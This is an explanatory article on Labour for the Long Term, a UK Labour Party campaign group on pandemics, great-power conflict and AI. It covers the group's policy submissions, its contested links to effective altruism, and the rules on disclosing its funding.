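# Labour for the Long Term: a campaign group on catastrophic risks in the UK Labour Party

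## What is Labour for the Long Term, and who set it up?

Labour for the Long Term (LLT) is a campaign group of UK Labour Party members who want the party to plan for dangers that may be decades away or could do harm on a national or global scale. It launched in late September 2022 at Labour's annual conference in Liverpool, when the party was in opposition. It has focused mainly on pandemics, war between great powers and emerging technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI). LLT is not an official party body. It has a committee and an advisory board, and its money comes from private donors it has not named. Critics describe it as an offshoot of the effective altruism movement, but LLT denies this.

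### How a members' group can influence Labour

Labour has many internal groups, some with formal status. Scientists for Labour, for instance, founded in 1994, is a "socialist society", a membership body affiliated to the party. Its members host events at party conference and write policy reports, some of which have led to meetings with shadow ministers (the opposition MPs who hold policy portfolios). During the Covid-19 pandemic they sent daily briefings to the shadow front bench, and Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, wrote to thank them.

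A group can do much of this without affiliation. The most visible method is the fringe event, a meeting held alongside the party conference but outside its official agenda. It gives organisers an audience of members and journalists, and a reason to invite a frontbencher to speak.

Policy submissions take a slower route through the National Policy Forum (NPF), the party body that develops the programme on which the manifesto draws. Before the 2023 conference, Grace Skelton of the consultancy Hawthorn Advisors described it as an elected group of party members, trade unionists and the Shadow Cabinet. The forum debates submissions and agrees a document, which conference delegates can amend before they endorse it. The leader's team then spends months listening to businesses, unions and others before a manifesto appears. A proposal can be dropped at any of these stages.

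Submitting a proposal at the start is much easier. In its *NPF Annual Report 2026* (2026), the Labour Party thanked individuals, businesses, community groups and charities for contributing to that year's consultation. A submission therefore shows what a group wants but isn't evidence that anyone in the party agreed.

The most direct ways for a group to influence MPs are to send frontbenchers briefings on the subjects they cover or to pay for a member of their staff. The MP then declares the money in the Register of Members' Financial Interests, Parliament's public record of donations, gifts and outside income. LLT's £30,000 for an adviser to Wes Streeting, then shadow health secretary, became public this way in 2022.

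In *Does ‘Longtermism’ belong in Labour?*, an essay for the journal Renewal, Jones and Klemperer (2022) explain that Labour has traditionally banned centralised organisations whose adherents pay in a share of their income and join the party to steer its policy. Labour automatically expels members of two Trotskyist groups, Socialist Appeal and the Alliance for Workers' Liberty. Jones and Klemperer report no ban on LLT or expulsion of its members.

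### Effective altruism, longtermism and kinds of risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and to fund and pursue them. The philosopher Peter Singer's utilitarianism inspired it. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, and Toby Ord set up institutions for the movement, including Giving What We Can in 2009 and the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012. Adherents pledge at least a tenth of their income to the causes they judge most effective. A standard example is buying mosquito nets, which are cheap and prevent malaria. In openDemocracy's *What is Labour for the Long Term*, the freelance journalist Andrew Kersley wrote that leading proponents oppose donations to cancer charities because they think even a cure would add too little to human lifespans for the money spent.

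Longtermism, which grew out of EA, is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. MacAskill made the popular case for it in *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, a month before LLT's launch. He built on Singer's argument that a passer-by's duty to save a drowning child is just as strong if the child is in another part of the world and the passer-by has the means to help. MacAskill added that distance in time matters no more than distance in space. Billions of people may live in the future, so on this view a danger that could stop them from ever existing matters a great deal.

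People disagree about how much the future should count. Someone can accept that governments should think about their citizens' great-grandchildren and go no further. MacAskill goes much further. In a 2019 paper that Jones and Klemperer quote, he suggested that one can often ignore effects within the first hundred or even thousand years, except to break ties. Singer himself has objected that this view can make present problems seem almost insignificant.

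A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a national or global scale, such as a severe pandemic or a nuclear war. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. A pandemic could be either, depending on its severity, but the choice of term affects which risks get priority. A virus that killed fifty million people and then died out would be a catastrophe by any ordinary measure. Someone who cares mainly about the far future would consider it a small loss compared with extinction. Nick Bostrom, one of the pioneers of longtermism, has called survivable disasters like this "mere ripples" on the sea of life.

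LLT has kept to the more modest vocabulary in public. In its *Submissions to the 2023 National Policy Forum* (2023), the group complained that the Conservative government's emergency plans neglected "long-term and catastrophic risks". Neither the submissions nor the article with which LLT introduced itself uses the word "existential". This shows how the group chose to address Labour members, but not necessarily what its organisers believe.

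### The founding article

LLT made its first public case in September 2022 on LabourList, a news and comment site about the party. The article began with that summer's fires in California, France and Norfolk. It then turned to the 2019 fire at Notre Dame and Greta Thunberg's speech at the European Parliament the next day, in which she said that fighting climate change would take "cathedral thinking", or laying the foundations before anyone knows how to shape the ceiling. LLT took the phrase as its motto. Notre Dame took from 1163 to 1345 to build, so its designers did not live to see it finished. The group wanted Labour to make policy in the same spirit, which it contrasted with the "headline-chasing short termism" of Westminster.

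This is a mild form of longtermism, since the 182 years the cathedral took are very few beside the million-year view in the subtitle of MacAskill's book. LLT also appealed to Labour's own concerns, writing that the poorest and most vulnerable suffer most in any large emergency, as they had with Covid. It quoted two frontbenchers in support: Fleur Anderson, the shadow minister responsible for resilience, on "whole-system emergencies", and Anneliese Dodds, who led the party's policy review, on how little attention policymakers had paid to the possibility of such crises. It conceded that these issues might not be at the front of people's minds during a cost-of-living crisis.

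LLT then set out three priorities, which it chose because it thought them important and neglected.

- **Pandemics.** LLT asked whether Covid had been a dress rehearsal for something more contagious or more deadly. It blamed the government for acting late, and noted that some people had stuck to hand washing when the evidence pointed to ventilation. It wanted better detection, quicker trials of vaccines and treatments, and stronger distribution.
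- **Great-power conflict.** The group backed military aid to Ukraine and thought nuclear war more likely than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. Its model for a response was the Cold War practice of non-proliferation treaties and of monitoring or restricting certain technologies.
- **Emerging technologies.** LLT expected that AI could transform the NHS and scientific research. It also feared that AI out of line with human values could worsen injustice and strengthen autocracies, and it asked for safeguards against misuse (including by armed forces), money for safety research and shared standards.

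Labour for the Long Term (LLT) used climate change for its opening and its motto but did not include it among the three. It treated climate change as a danger people already understood, and asked them to apply the same foresight to other dangers. By March 2023 the group listed fighting climate change among its aims. In an undated vision statement, it called for "social-democratic answers" and hoped to see Britain lead the world in green technology.

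Kersley replied to the metaphor in openDemocracy, writing that building Notre Dame did nothing for the poor and hungry who lived in its shadow. His objection is aimed at people who would look only to the distant future. It fits the strong longtermism of MacAskill's 2019 paper better than LLT's article, where most of the proposals would protect people now alive. It still has some force as a point about budgets, since a government can't spend the same money on both preparing for the next pandemic and cutting this winter's waiting lists.

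### The launch in Liverpool

The first event took place at the conference in late September 2022. The exact day is uncertain because LabourList announced it for 11am on "Tuesday 26 September", but the 26th was a Monday that year.

Jones and Klemperer attended and found the room packed. Jane Davidson, a former environment and sustainability minister in the Welsh Government, discussed Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act, a 2015 law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. Fleur Anderson spoke on preparing for pandemics. Stephen Bush of the Financial Times talked about how to give institutions incentives to build resilience. Luke Kemp, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, outlined the threats from climate change, nuclear conflict, AI and biological weapons.

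So three of the four speakers dealt with ordinary questions of government, and AI was one item in Kemp's list. LLT's invitation to Kemp also makes the event look less like a recruiting meeting for longtermism, because he was one of the better-known critics within the field of existential risk. He and the researcher Carla Cremer had written a paper criticising what they call the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, which combines three ideas: that humans could create better-off post-human beings, that what matters is the total amount of happiness, and that possible future lives are worth no less than present ones. Cremer and Kemp argued that this approach dominated the field and had skewed its research, for example towards speeding up some technologies rather than preventing them or putting them under democratic control.

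### Committee, advisers and staff

Who founded LLT is still unclear. The LabourList article explains why "we" set the group up but does not identify "we", and neither Jones and Klemperer nor Kersley named a founder. LLT had a committee, including a treasurer, and a separate advisory board. Jones and Klemperer reported that a good part of the committee and two thirds of the advisers belonged to the EA community. The group's website listed several Labour MPs as supporters.

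In September 2022 LLT also advertised for a policy and operations manager, at a pro-rata salary of £35,000 to £50,000 a year. Neither account says whether anyone took the job. Kersley understood that the group hoped to place more advisers and other staff with MPs and decision-makers across the party.

Very few people are publicly linked to the group. One of its 2023 submissions, on national resilience, lists Tom Blake as the contact, with an LLT email address but no title. Hannah O'Rourke has sat on the advisory board, according to *Hannah O’Rourke*, her contributor biography on the website of the Labour group Progress. She is well connected in the party, having co-founded Campaign Lab, served as a director of Labour Together and convened the review of Labour's 2019 election defeat.

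LLT also worked with people whose public roles were in other organisations. *R&D for Economic Security from Future Pandemics* (Dalmia, Creed and colleagues, 2022), published in December 2022, set out a plan for research spending. Blake was one of its six authors. LLT later called the paper its own briefing, but it is on the website of Scientists for Labour, and the head of the UK BioIndustry Association credited that society when he endorsed it. Three of the other authors, Sanjush Dalmia, Isabel Creed and Conor Cooper, appear to be the people of those names listed on the executive committee in Scientists for Labour's *About Us*. The CBI, Britain's main employers' organisation, and the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry also endorsed the briefing. LLT was three months old and would have struggled to gather these endorsements alone, so the tie to an established society probably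 helped.

### Activity since the launch

The two groups also tried to influence the party through its local members. Scientists for Labour's *R&D for Security from Future Pandemics*, written jointly with LLT, is a model motion that members can put to a vote in their local branch or Constituency Labour Party. A branch that passed it would call on the national party to commit to more research on pandemics, and on its own MP to work with scientists towards that goal. The motion is undated, but it probably comes from the winter of 2022–23, because it refers to a record NHS waiting list of seven million, a figure that the English list first reached in the autumn of 2022.

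In March 2023 LLT sent the NPF four submissions, on AI and data, semiconductor supply chains, resilience, and pandemic preparedness. They were for the round of policy-making that the forum settled over a long weekend that July, subject to endorsement by the October conference. By the time of the conference, other Labour groups were taking up some of the same issues. Labour Digital's *Join us at Labour Conference 2023* (2023) advertised a fringe panel for 9 October on how a Labour government should regulate AI.

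Those March submissions are the last known documents with both LLT's name and a firm date. O'Rourke's undated biography may be later. It appears beside the only article of hers that the site lists, *Sunak’s AI Safety Summit* (O’Rourke, 2023), from 1 November 2023. She could have written the biography then or updated it since.

Ordinary web searches find no LLT activity after that, and no announcement that the group has closed. These searches are weak evidence, because a fringe meeting may be recorded only in the conference guide. The guides for 2023 to 2026 are the obvious place to look for later meetings. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether LLT is still active.

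## What has it asked Labour to do?

LLT's known proposals all date from the roughly seven months between its launch in September 2022 and its submissions to the National Policy Forum in March 2023. They range from laboratory safety to housing. Someone could support most of them without believing in longtermism, and several extended work the Conservative government was already doing.

### The first briefings

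Jones and Klemperer read LLT's first policy briefings in autumn 2022 and thought them clear and well researched. They picked out four ideas: new biosecurity institutions, a bar on AI in nuclear weapons systems, algorithmic impact assessments and "street votes". They described each in only a few words, so some of the detail is uncertain.

A biosecurity institution works to prevent, detect and contain dangerous outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. It is unclear what powers LLT wanted the new ones to have, or which department would run them. A permanent body could help counter what Dalmia and colleagues, in the pandemic briefing of December 2022, called a "panic-and-neglect cycle", in which governments spend heavily once an epidemic has started and cut back in the years between epidemics, when the money would do most good. Its officials would at least have a reason to resist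 the cuts, because biosecurity would be their whole job.

AI could misread nuclear warning data, or speed up a crisis until leaders have no time to question what they see. Britain, France and the United States had already said in 2022 that humans would stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. LLT's proposal, as Jones and Klemperer worded it, went further and would bar AI anywhere in nuclear weapons systems, which could include programs that only sift sensor data for a human analyst. How much it would change depends on which uses LLT meant to bar.

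An algorithmic impact assessment is a written check an organisation makes before using an automated system, for example to rank benefit claims. The organisation records what the system does, whom it might harm and how it will reduce the harm. LLT returned to this idea in 2023.

Street votes would let the residents of a street allow more building on it. A group of residents would draw up rules for what owners may build, such as two extra storeys in a given style, and all the residents would vote on them. If a large enough majority agreed, every owner would get planning permission within those rules. Supporters expect residents to say yes because permission makes their homes more valuable, whereas they gain little from a development around the corner. Jones and Klemperer found street votes a strange choice for a Labour group, since the policy's main promoter was the libertarian Adam Smith Institute.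 The policy also has no obvious connection with catastrophic risk. The Conservative government was already legislating for street votes when LLT launched, and LLT left housing out of its 2023 submissions.

### AI and data

LLT tied its AI submission to the "Harnessing Data for Public Good" mission in Labour's 2022 industrial strategy. Its main new proposal was a "compute fund". LLT noted that training a leading AI model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, more than most academics, charities and small firms could afford. The fund would give them free or subsidised computing if they were building socially useful AI, or auditing AI systems and researching their safety and security. LLT also wanted unions, co-operatives and small businesses to use the fund to build tools that compete with those of the big technology companies. LLT didn't propose a budget or explain who would choose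 between applicants.

LLT hoped the fund would let unions and academics "scrutinise, audit and hold accountable" commercial systems. It would have helped more with independent research than with inspecting those systems, which takes access as well as computing power. A university with a subsidised supercomputer can train its own model or study one that a company has published, but it can't examine the inner workings of a model that the company keeps on its own servers. LLT didn't propose a right of access for auditors.

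LLT's next idea, a law requiring impact assessments, could have closed some of that gap. The group said only that Labour "could" legislate. As models, it pointed to drafts of the EU's AI Act, which included an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, and to Canada, which already required its public agencies to assess automated systems. Canadian officials answer a questionnaire that sorts each system into one of four impact levels, and the higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review.

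The group also wanted the state to require assurance from any company that sold AI to the public sector or wanted access to public data. Assurance means evidence that a system works as described and that someone has checked it for harms. Government can set such conditions in its own contracts without regulating the whole economy, but they don't apply to a company that sells only to private customers. LLT said ministers could also advise companies on good practice and sponsor prizes for better ways of assessing risk.

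LLT thought that the Competition and Markets Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom had the capacity to enforce these measures, or were building it, but that the Equality and Human Rights Commission had few resources for AI. The last Labour government set up the commission to tackle discrimination and protect human rights. LLT asked the next Labour government to give it more power and money to investigate harms from AI, but again did not say how much money.

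The AI submission does not call for developers to need permission to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, or for officials to test these models before release. Nor does it discuss the possibility that people might lose control of an AI system. LLT had come closer to that subject in its founding article, *Labour for the Long Term let's bring cathedral thinking to policy making* (LabourList, 2022), where it warned of AI "not aligned with our shared human values". Timing may be part of the reason for the omission. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month as the submissions, and frontier regulation became prominent in British politics only later that year.

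LLT has no known later paper on frontier AI. Scientists for Labour, its partner on the pandemic briefing, did publish again on AI. Its *Our Reports and Briefings* includes a March 2024 report on protecting elections from deepfakes, but the entry doesn't mention LLT. TIME reported that by the 2024 election Labour was promising "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That went further on frontier AI than anything LLT is known to have asked for.

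### Semiconductors

LLT wrote about chips partly because advanced AI needs advanced chips. The United States, Britain and their allies controlled key parts of the supply chain. LLT argued that this lead helped keep advanced computing under democratic oversight, and that China's effort to build its own industry threatened it. The Conservative government had promised a semiconductor strategy by autumn 2022 and was half a year late. LLT wanted Labour to press for that strategy and to prepare its own, with three aims.

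- To grow the industry, Labour would set up a body in each of Britain's five chip clusters to bring together companies, universities and government. It would sponsor engineering degrees, and make tax credits for research simpler and more generous towards plant and machinery. It would also explore a dedicated research fund and an "open access fab" in South Wales, a plant where firms and researchers could make chips without owning the factory.
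- To guard against disruption, it would explore a new organisation of allied countries on chip supply, and ask to join the relevant parts of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council.
- To deal with security risks, it would add semiconductors to the thirteen sectors that government classed as critical national infrastructure. It would also review how well the law on foreign takeovers protected the industry. LLT had in mind Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh chip plant that ministers ordered its Chinese-owned buyer to sell in November 2022, more than a year after the purchase.

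This is the most conventional of the four submissions. LLT drew on a House of Commons committee, a research centre at Georgetown University and the Centre for Policy Studies, a think tank that Margaret Thatcher helped found. The submission described the American controls on chip exports to China but didn't ask for British ones.

The measures also fit the argument only loosely. LLT justified them by the importance of the most advanced chips, which Britain doesn't manufacture. The South Wales cluster specialises in compound semiconductors, used in things like power electronics and communications. A new plant there might be good for Welsh jobs, but it would do little to secure the processors that train AI models. Most of those are made in Taiwan, which LLT didn't mention. The demand for a government strategy soon lapsed, because ministers published one in May 2023.

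### National resilience

In December 2022 the government published its Resilience Framework, a plan for dealing with emergencies up to 2030. LLT welcomed parts of it, including a new head of resilience and tougher standards for private companies. It then named five faults and listed twelve remedies, most of which address one of those faults.

- **No whole-of-society approach.** LLT wanted to educate families about emergencies and build resilience into planning requirements. It also wanted legal force for the standards that apply to Local Resilience Forums, the partnerships in which councils, emergency services and the NHS prepare together.
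- **Too little attention to vulnerable people.** Government would adopt an index of social vulnerability, to show where an emergency would hurt people most. Ministers would report to Parliament each year on how risks affect different areas and groups, and people from those groups would join the government's advisory body.
- **Slow reform.** Labour would bring the commitments for 2030 forward to 2027 or earlier.
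- **Weak risk management.** LLT recommended the "three lines of defence" model, common in banks and large companies. The people who run a service manage its risks, a separate team checks and challenges them, and independent auditors check both.
- **Nothing on long-term and catastrophic risks.** Government would look further ahead and include unlikely dangers, both when it assesses risks and when it rehearses for them. It would also write a strategy for each of the gravest.

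The last of these is closest to LLT's founding purpose. The National Security Risk Assessment is the government's confidential ranking of dangers by likelihood and impact, and ministers publish a version of it as the National Risk Register. At the time, it looked between two and five years ahead. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening in any one year has about a 2% chance of happening within two years, 5% within five and 40% within fifty. A short window therefore makes it easier to put off dealing with the same danger. A longer one would also pick up risks that are negligible now but growing.

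LLT's own evidence suggests that a better list of risks isn't enough. Dalmia and colleagues pointed out that pandemics had been at the top of the public register since 2008 and that successive governments still failed to act. Because the failure on pandemics came after the assessment, the less eye-catching proposals, on exercises and on strategies for particular risks, are at least as important as the longer timeframe. LLT didn't cost any of its twelve proposals, although it referred readers to a fuller briefing on its website.

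### The pandemic pledge

LLT's most specific request was that Labour declare a national objective of making Britain the best prepared country in the world for pandemics, and spend 0.04% of GDP a year on it, which LLT estimated at about £1.4 billion. According to LLT, the Biden administration intended to spend the same share of GDP.

Those figures are inconsistent. British GDP was roughly £2.5 trillion in 2022, and 0.04% of that is £1 billion. A budget of £1.4 billion would be nearly 0.06%.

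The mistake seems to start in the December briefing, which gives 0.05% of GDP as the same £1.4 billion. Dalmia and colleagues appear to have put a pound sign on a dollar figure. They began with a White House request for $88.2 billion over five years, which the briefing prints in pounds. Of that, $52 billion was for research and development, which comes to $10.4 billion a year, or 0.05% of American GDP in 2019 (about $21.4 trillion). They then applied that share to British GDP, using a World Bank series that is also in dollars and stood at about $2.8 trillion for 2019. The result is $1.4 billion, or about £1.1 billion at that year's exchange rate.

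The 0.04% in the later submission may come from dividing the same $10.4 billion by American GDP for 2022, which was larger, and leaving the £1.4 billion unchanged. LLT also changed which American spending Labour would match. The briefing compared research budgets, whereas the submission referred to spending on pandemic preparedness in general, which would mean the whole $88.2 billion. The cost to Britain depends heavily on which of the two Labour would match.

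| What Labour would match | Share of US GDP | Yearly cost at UK GDP of £2.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Research part, against 2019 US GDP | 0.049% | £1.2 billion |
| Research part, against 2022 US GDP | 0.041% | £1.0 billion |
| Whole request, against 2019 US GDP | 0.082% | £2.1 billion |
| Whole request, against 2022 US GDP | 0.069% | £1.7 billion |

So £1.4 billion is too high for the research part and too low for the whole. There was also less spending to match than LLT implied, because this was a request that Congress didn't grant. The case for spending more on pandemics doesn't depend on either point, but a shadow minister who repeated the pledge would have been wrong by about £400 million a year.

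Most of the money, £1.2 billion a year for fifteen years, would go to joint research programmes run by the public funding councils for medicine, engineering and biology. Another £100 million a year would fund a grant competition for companies. The new Advanced Research and Invention Agency would also offer prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it. In March LLT added a request for more funding for the Pandemic Institute in Liverpool.

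The research would cover vaccines that can be adapted quickly to a new virus, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, sequencing of wastewater to spot outbreaks, better protective equipment, and air filtration or germ-killing light for indoor spaces. Dalmia and colleagues adapted the list from an American commission on biodefence. They also wanted to steer money away from "gain-of-function" experiments, which can make a virus more dangerous, and the collection of new viruses from wildlife, because they considered both too risky.

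Their economic argument is that companies underinvest here even by the standards of medical research. Development is expensive and often fails, much of the benefit goes to people who never pay the company, and few customers want a pandemic product between pandemics. They also argued that public money could attract private money, citing government research which found that £1 of public research spending leads on average to between £1.96 and £2.34 of extra private spending. The figure for an earlier biomedicine competition was £3.99 to £5.09, but this may overstate the effect, because competition winners are likely to be firms that investors would have backed anyway. They admitted that there was little evidence on which kind of incentive works best.

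Labour had already promised to raise public and private research spending from about 2.4% of GDP to 3%, and LLT wanted the pandemic money to come partly out of that increase. This made the request easier to grant, since £1.4 billion is about a tenth of the roughly £15 billion a year that the increase implies. But LLT also wanted to redirect existing research budgets, and didn't say how much money it would move or which fields would lose it.

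Both LLT and Scientists for Labour have treated the briefing as their own. Scientists for Labour lists it among its reports, dated January 2023, and says it led to meetings with eight MPs. Its authors seem to have come from both groups, so it was almost certainly a joint paper, though its front page names only the six individuals.

### A law for future generations

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, which Jane Davidson discussed at LLT's launch, sets goals rather than listing measures like these. Its seven goals include a more prosperous, equal and resilient Wales. Welsh ministers, councils, health boards and other public bodies must publish objectives that serve the goals and take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives. They must also try to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own. Under the Act, this involves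 thinking long term, preventing problems, joining up policies, working with other bodies and involving the people affected.

A Future Generations Commissioner advises public bodies, reviews their work and makes recommendations. A body has to respond in public, and it can decline a recommendation if it has a good reason. The Act changes how officials must reach and explain decisions, but the commissioner can't overrule them.

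LLT doesn't appear to have proposed a British version, although the crossbench peer John Bird had already introduced a bill for one in the House of Lords. The founding article, the December briefing and the four submissions contain no proposal for such a law. Jones and Klemperer gave only examples from the first briefings, so one of those briefings may have included one. The closest proposal in LLT's known papers is its demand for a longer-range risk assessment, which is much narrower.

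### Arguing from security, growth and fairness

In the founding article LLT had appealed openly to "future generations". Its papers for policymakers appeal much more to a Labour government's self-interest. On pandemics, LLT began by telling the forum that Labour was eight points behind the Conservatives on security and that 88% of the public saw disease prevention as a security issue. It said Covid inquiry hearings that summer would provide "media moments". Dalmia and colleagues added that recessions lose governing parties votes, so a pandemic could hurt the next Labour government electorally, as the financial crisis had hurt the last one.

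Growth comes up nearly as often. LLT described checking AI systems as a potential export industry, and the pandemic briefing promised investment in life sciences. Its supporters included trade bodies for drug and biotechnology companies, whose members stood to receive some of the grants. The third appeal is to fairness. The briefing noted that Covid had worse effects in deprived areas, among ethnic minorities and in the north of England, and LLT presented the compute fund as a way to shift power from technology companies to workers. LLT's undated vision statement also calls for "a fair and resilient future".

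LLT hardly mentions the distant future. Its resilience submission refers to "our children and grandchildren", and its standard description of itself refers to "generations to come". LLT did not estimate how many people might live in future or argue that their numbers should decide today's priorities. It wrote little even about engineered pandemics, a central worry for longtermists. Dalmia and colleagues gave two sentences to viruses that someone might release by accident or on purpose, and used them to make a point about national defence during the war in Ukraine.

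## Is it part of the effective altruism movement, and who pays for it?

LLT's papers mostly read like ordinary Labour policy documents, so the case for linking the group to effective altruism (EA) rests largely on who runs it. Critics tend to conflate three claims: that the organisers belong to the EA community, that EA organisations fund the group, and that they direct it. There is good evidence that many of the organisers belong to the community. Nobody has published evidence that EA organisations fund or direct LLT, but LLT won't name its donors, so outsiders can't check what it says about them.

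### The organisers' ties

Jones and Klemperer made the original case in Renewal. Their article is dated 27 November 2022 but probably appeared in October, because it describes LLT's September launch as having happened the previous month. It still lists Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in early November, as one of EA's billionaire backers.

They counted a good part of the committee and two thirds of the advisers as EAs, but didn't give the size of either body or explain how they decided who was an EA. EA has no single membership list, and someone might count as part of it for taking the giving pledge, going to meetings or working at a research centre that the movement funds.

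LLT's treasurer is the strongest example of a link to effective altruism (EA). The website of Cambridge's Science and Policy Exchange described him as active in "the EA policy world", where he coordinated an informal group of EAs involved with Labour. One LLT adviser worked at a research centre close to EA and had co-written evidence to Parliament with Nick Bostrom. An organiser for Effective Altruism UK also mentioned LLT's launch in a monthly round-up on the movement's online forum.

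The overlap in priorities is weaker evidence of a link to effective altruism. MacAskill's book recommends work on AI, engineered pandemics and technological stagnation, which partly matches LLT's three priorities, but governments also plan for pandemics and nuclear war. Kersley argued in openDemocracy that AI and nuclear annihilation rarely appear together outside EA circles. That is a better argument, though LLT's programme also covered flood planning and chip factories.

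Street votes may be stronger evidence of a link to EA, because catastrophic risk doesn't explain why LLT would want them. In *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up*, an article for the left-wing outlet Novara Media, Tiratelli (2023) reported that they were one of LLT's six key campaigns. He linked the policy to London YIMBY, a group that campaigns for more housebuilding and that EAs had praised as the most effective organisation working on the housing crisis. If LLT got some of its ideas from EA circles, it could easily have picked this one up there, but it could also have found it in the newspapers, since Conservative ministers were backing the policy.

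Neither later article adds much about the organisers. Kersley credited Renewal with first noticing the overlap in priorities, and he mentioned "historic links to EA" among board members but named no one. Tiratelli, who teaches sociology at University College London and has given away a tenth of his income since 2014, offered no new evidence about the committee or advisers. Both men did get new answers from LLT.

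LLT distanced itself from EA more firmly over time. At the launch, committee members told Jones and Klemperer that LLT wasn't an EA organisation and welcomed a range of views, but agreed that it shared many of EA organisations' concerns. In December 2022 openDemocracy reported LLT's statement that it had no "affiliations or funding from groups related to Effective Altruism". By April 2023 LLT was telling Tiratelli that it did not campaign for longtermism or align itself with either longtermism or EA. Instead, it quoted Keir Starmer on making the world safer for the next generation.

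FTX had collapsed in between, which gave any political group a reason to distance itself from EA. The journalists may also have asked different questions. The denial of longtermism is hard to reconcile with the group's name, although it fits the policy papers fairly well. Carla Cremer, a researcher who wrote with Luke Kemp on existential risk, told Jones and Klemperer that EA's real diversity makes it easy for members to escape criticism, because they can always point to others who don't hold the criticised view.

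### Funding and direction

LLT told journalists at its launch that it had received no money from any official EA organisation and that its income came from "private individuals". It told Kersley that these donors were UK citizens who support Labour, and told Tiratelli that they gave "in a personal capacity".

If all this is true, it rules out grants from bodies such as Open Philanthropy, then one of the movement's largest funders. It also rules out personal gifts from EA's best-known billionaires, because Bankman-Fried and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz are American and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is Estonian. All of LLT's money could still have come from committed British EAs who gave from their own salaries, including people who worked for EA organisations.

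Some of the movement's major donors openly funded similar work in Parliament. The All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations was an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers, chaired by the Labour MP Bambos Charalambous. Tiratelli found that it had received £242,000 from prominent EA supporters, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, and was one of the twenty richest APPGs. He could report this because Parliament requires APPGs to register their larger donations. The donors' support for the APPG makes similar support for LLT plausible, but it isn't evidence that LLT received any.

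There is even less evidence about who directs LLT. Cremer called EAs a "coordinated community" and expected LLT to share ideas with the rest of it, and perhaps to coordinate with other members. Speaking more broadly, Kemp said in a November 2022 interview with Jones and Klemperer, *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and democracy*, that EA funders set up bodies to carry the movement's expertise into government. One of his examples was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which began with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

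That is probably the Georgetown centre LLT drew on for its semiconductor submission. If so, research paid for by EA donors shaped one of LLT's papers. But the same submission also used a Thatcherite think tank, and drawing on a group's research doesn't show that the group runs LLT. No one has produced an instruction from an EA body to LLT, or a grant with conditions attached. LLT's choice of Kemp as a launch speaker also counts against the idea that EA ran it, since he was a critic of EA who later told Renewal that it had a "streak of authoritarianism".

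### How much money LLT had

LLT's known costs were modest for national politics but high for a new group of party members. The policy adviser it gave Wes Streeting cost £30,000 for the first year. Jones and Klemperer say a conference event like LLT's normally costs around £5,000. The policy and operations manager it advertised for would have cost £35,000 to £50,000 in salary, if LLT filled the post and made it full-time. Together these would come to £70,000 to £85,000 in a year, before employer's taxes and spending on the website and briefings.

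Organisers of several other internal Labour groups told Jones and Klemperer their usual budgets, and none came close to LLT's declared spending. Kersley thought the job advert pointed to more money than most of Labour's affiliated socialist societies had. Tiratelli made the same comparison with Labour for a Green New Deal, which campaigns on climate policy. None of them published the other groups' figures, but it is believable that LLT had more money, because it gave a shadow minister an adviser before holding its first event, which few volunteer groups can afford to do.

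A budget of this size doesn't require a billionaire, however. Median full-time pay in Britain was about £33,000 in 2022, and about two dozen people on that salary could raise £80,000 by each giving a tenth of it. Two or three well-paid donors could give as much.

### What the law required it to disclose

TheyWorkForYou's *Changes to the Register of Members' Interests* shows that Streeting's entry in the Register of Members' Financial Interests lists LLT as an "unincorporated association" with a "private" address. An unincorporated association is the usual legal form for a club or voluntary group. An MP has to name the association that made a donation but does not have to name the people who gave the association its money.

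Parliament partly closed that gap in 2009. Under the rules in force in 2022, an association that made political contributions of more than £25,000 in a calendar year had 30 days to notify the Electoral Commission, according to the *Political Parties and Elections Act 2009 Explanatory Notes* (2009). It then had to report gifts of more than £7,500 received in that year, the year before or the year after. Contributions include gifts to MPs and parties, but not a group's spending on its own staff and events.

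Whether LLT exceeded the threshold for notifying the Commission depends on how the law counts the adviser. If the first year's support was a single contribution, made when Streeting accepted it in August 2022, it was worth £30,000 and LLT had to notify the Commission. If each month counts separately, at £2,500 a month, LLT gave £12,500 in 2022. The register shows that the support continued until November 2023, which would make £25,000 for that year, equal to the old threshold but not over it. The thresholds have since risen to £37,270 and £11,180, a change that the Electoral Reform Society's *ERS Briefing on Political Finance* (2026) dates to 2023.

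Even a group that had to report could keep most of its donors private. Ten people giving £7,500 each would have covered LLT's likely costs for a year without having to be named. The Electoral Reform Society's *There is a dangerous loophole in our political financing rules* explains that an individual who donates directly to a party has to be on the electoral register, but someone who donates to an unincorporated association does not. LLT said its donors were UK citizens, but these rules did not require it to give that assurance.

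Stricter rules might have applied to LLT. Electoral law treats an organisation made up wholly or mainly of one party's members as a "members association", which must report large donations it receives whether or not it passes money on to politicians. Labour Together, another internal Labour group, had to report in this way and reported 27 donations worth £739,492 late, one by 1,292 days, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Labour Together* (2026). The Commission fined it in 2021. LLT described itself as a group of Labour members, but its LabourList article only invited supporters to join a mailing list, so it may not have had members in the legal sense.

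Web searches find no Electoral Commission page that names an LLT donor, but they don't reliably cover the Commission's database, which could contain a report. Finding no report there wouldn't rule out reportable donations either, because the Commission doesn't catch every group that should register. Good Law Project's *Shadowy groups that poured £500,000 into politics failed to register in 2023* listed associations that had failed to register, and the Commission replied that it hadn't reviewed any of them.

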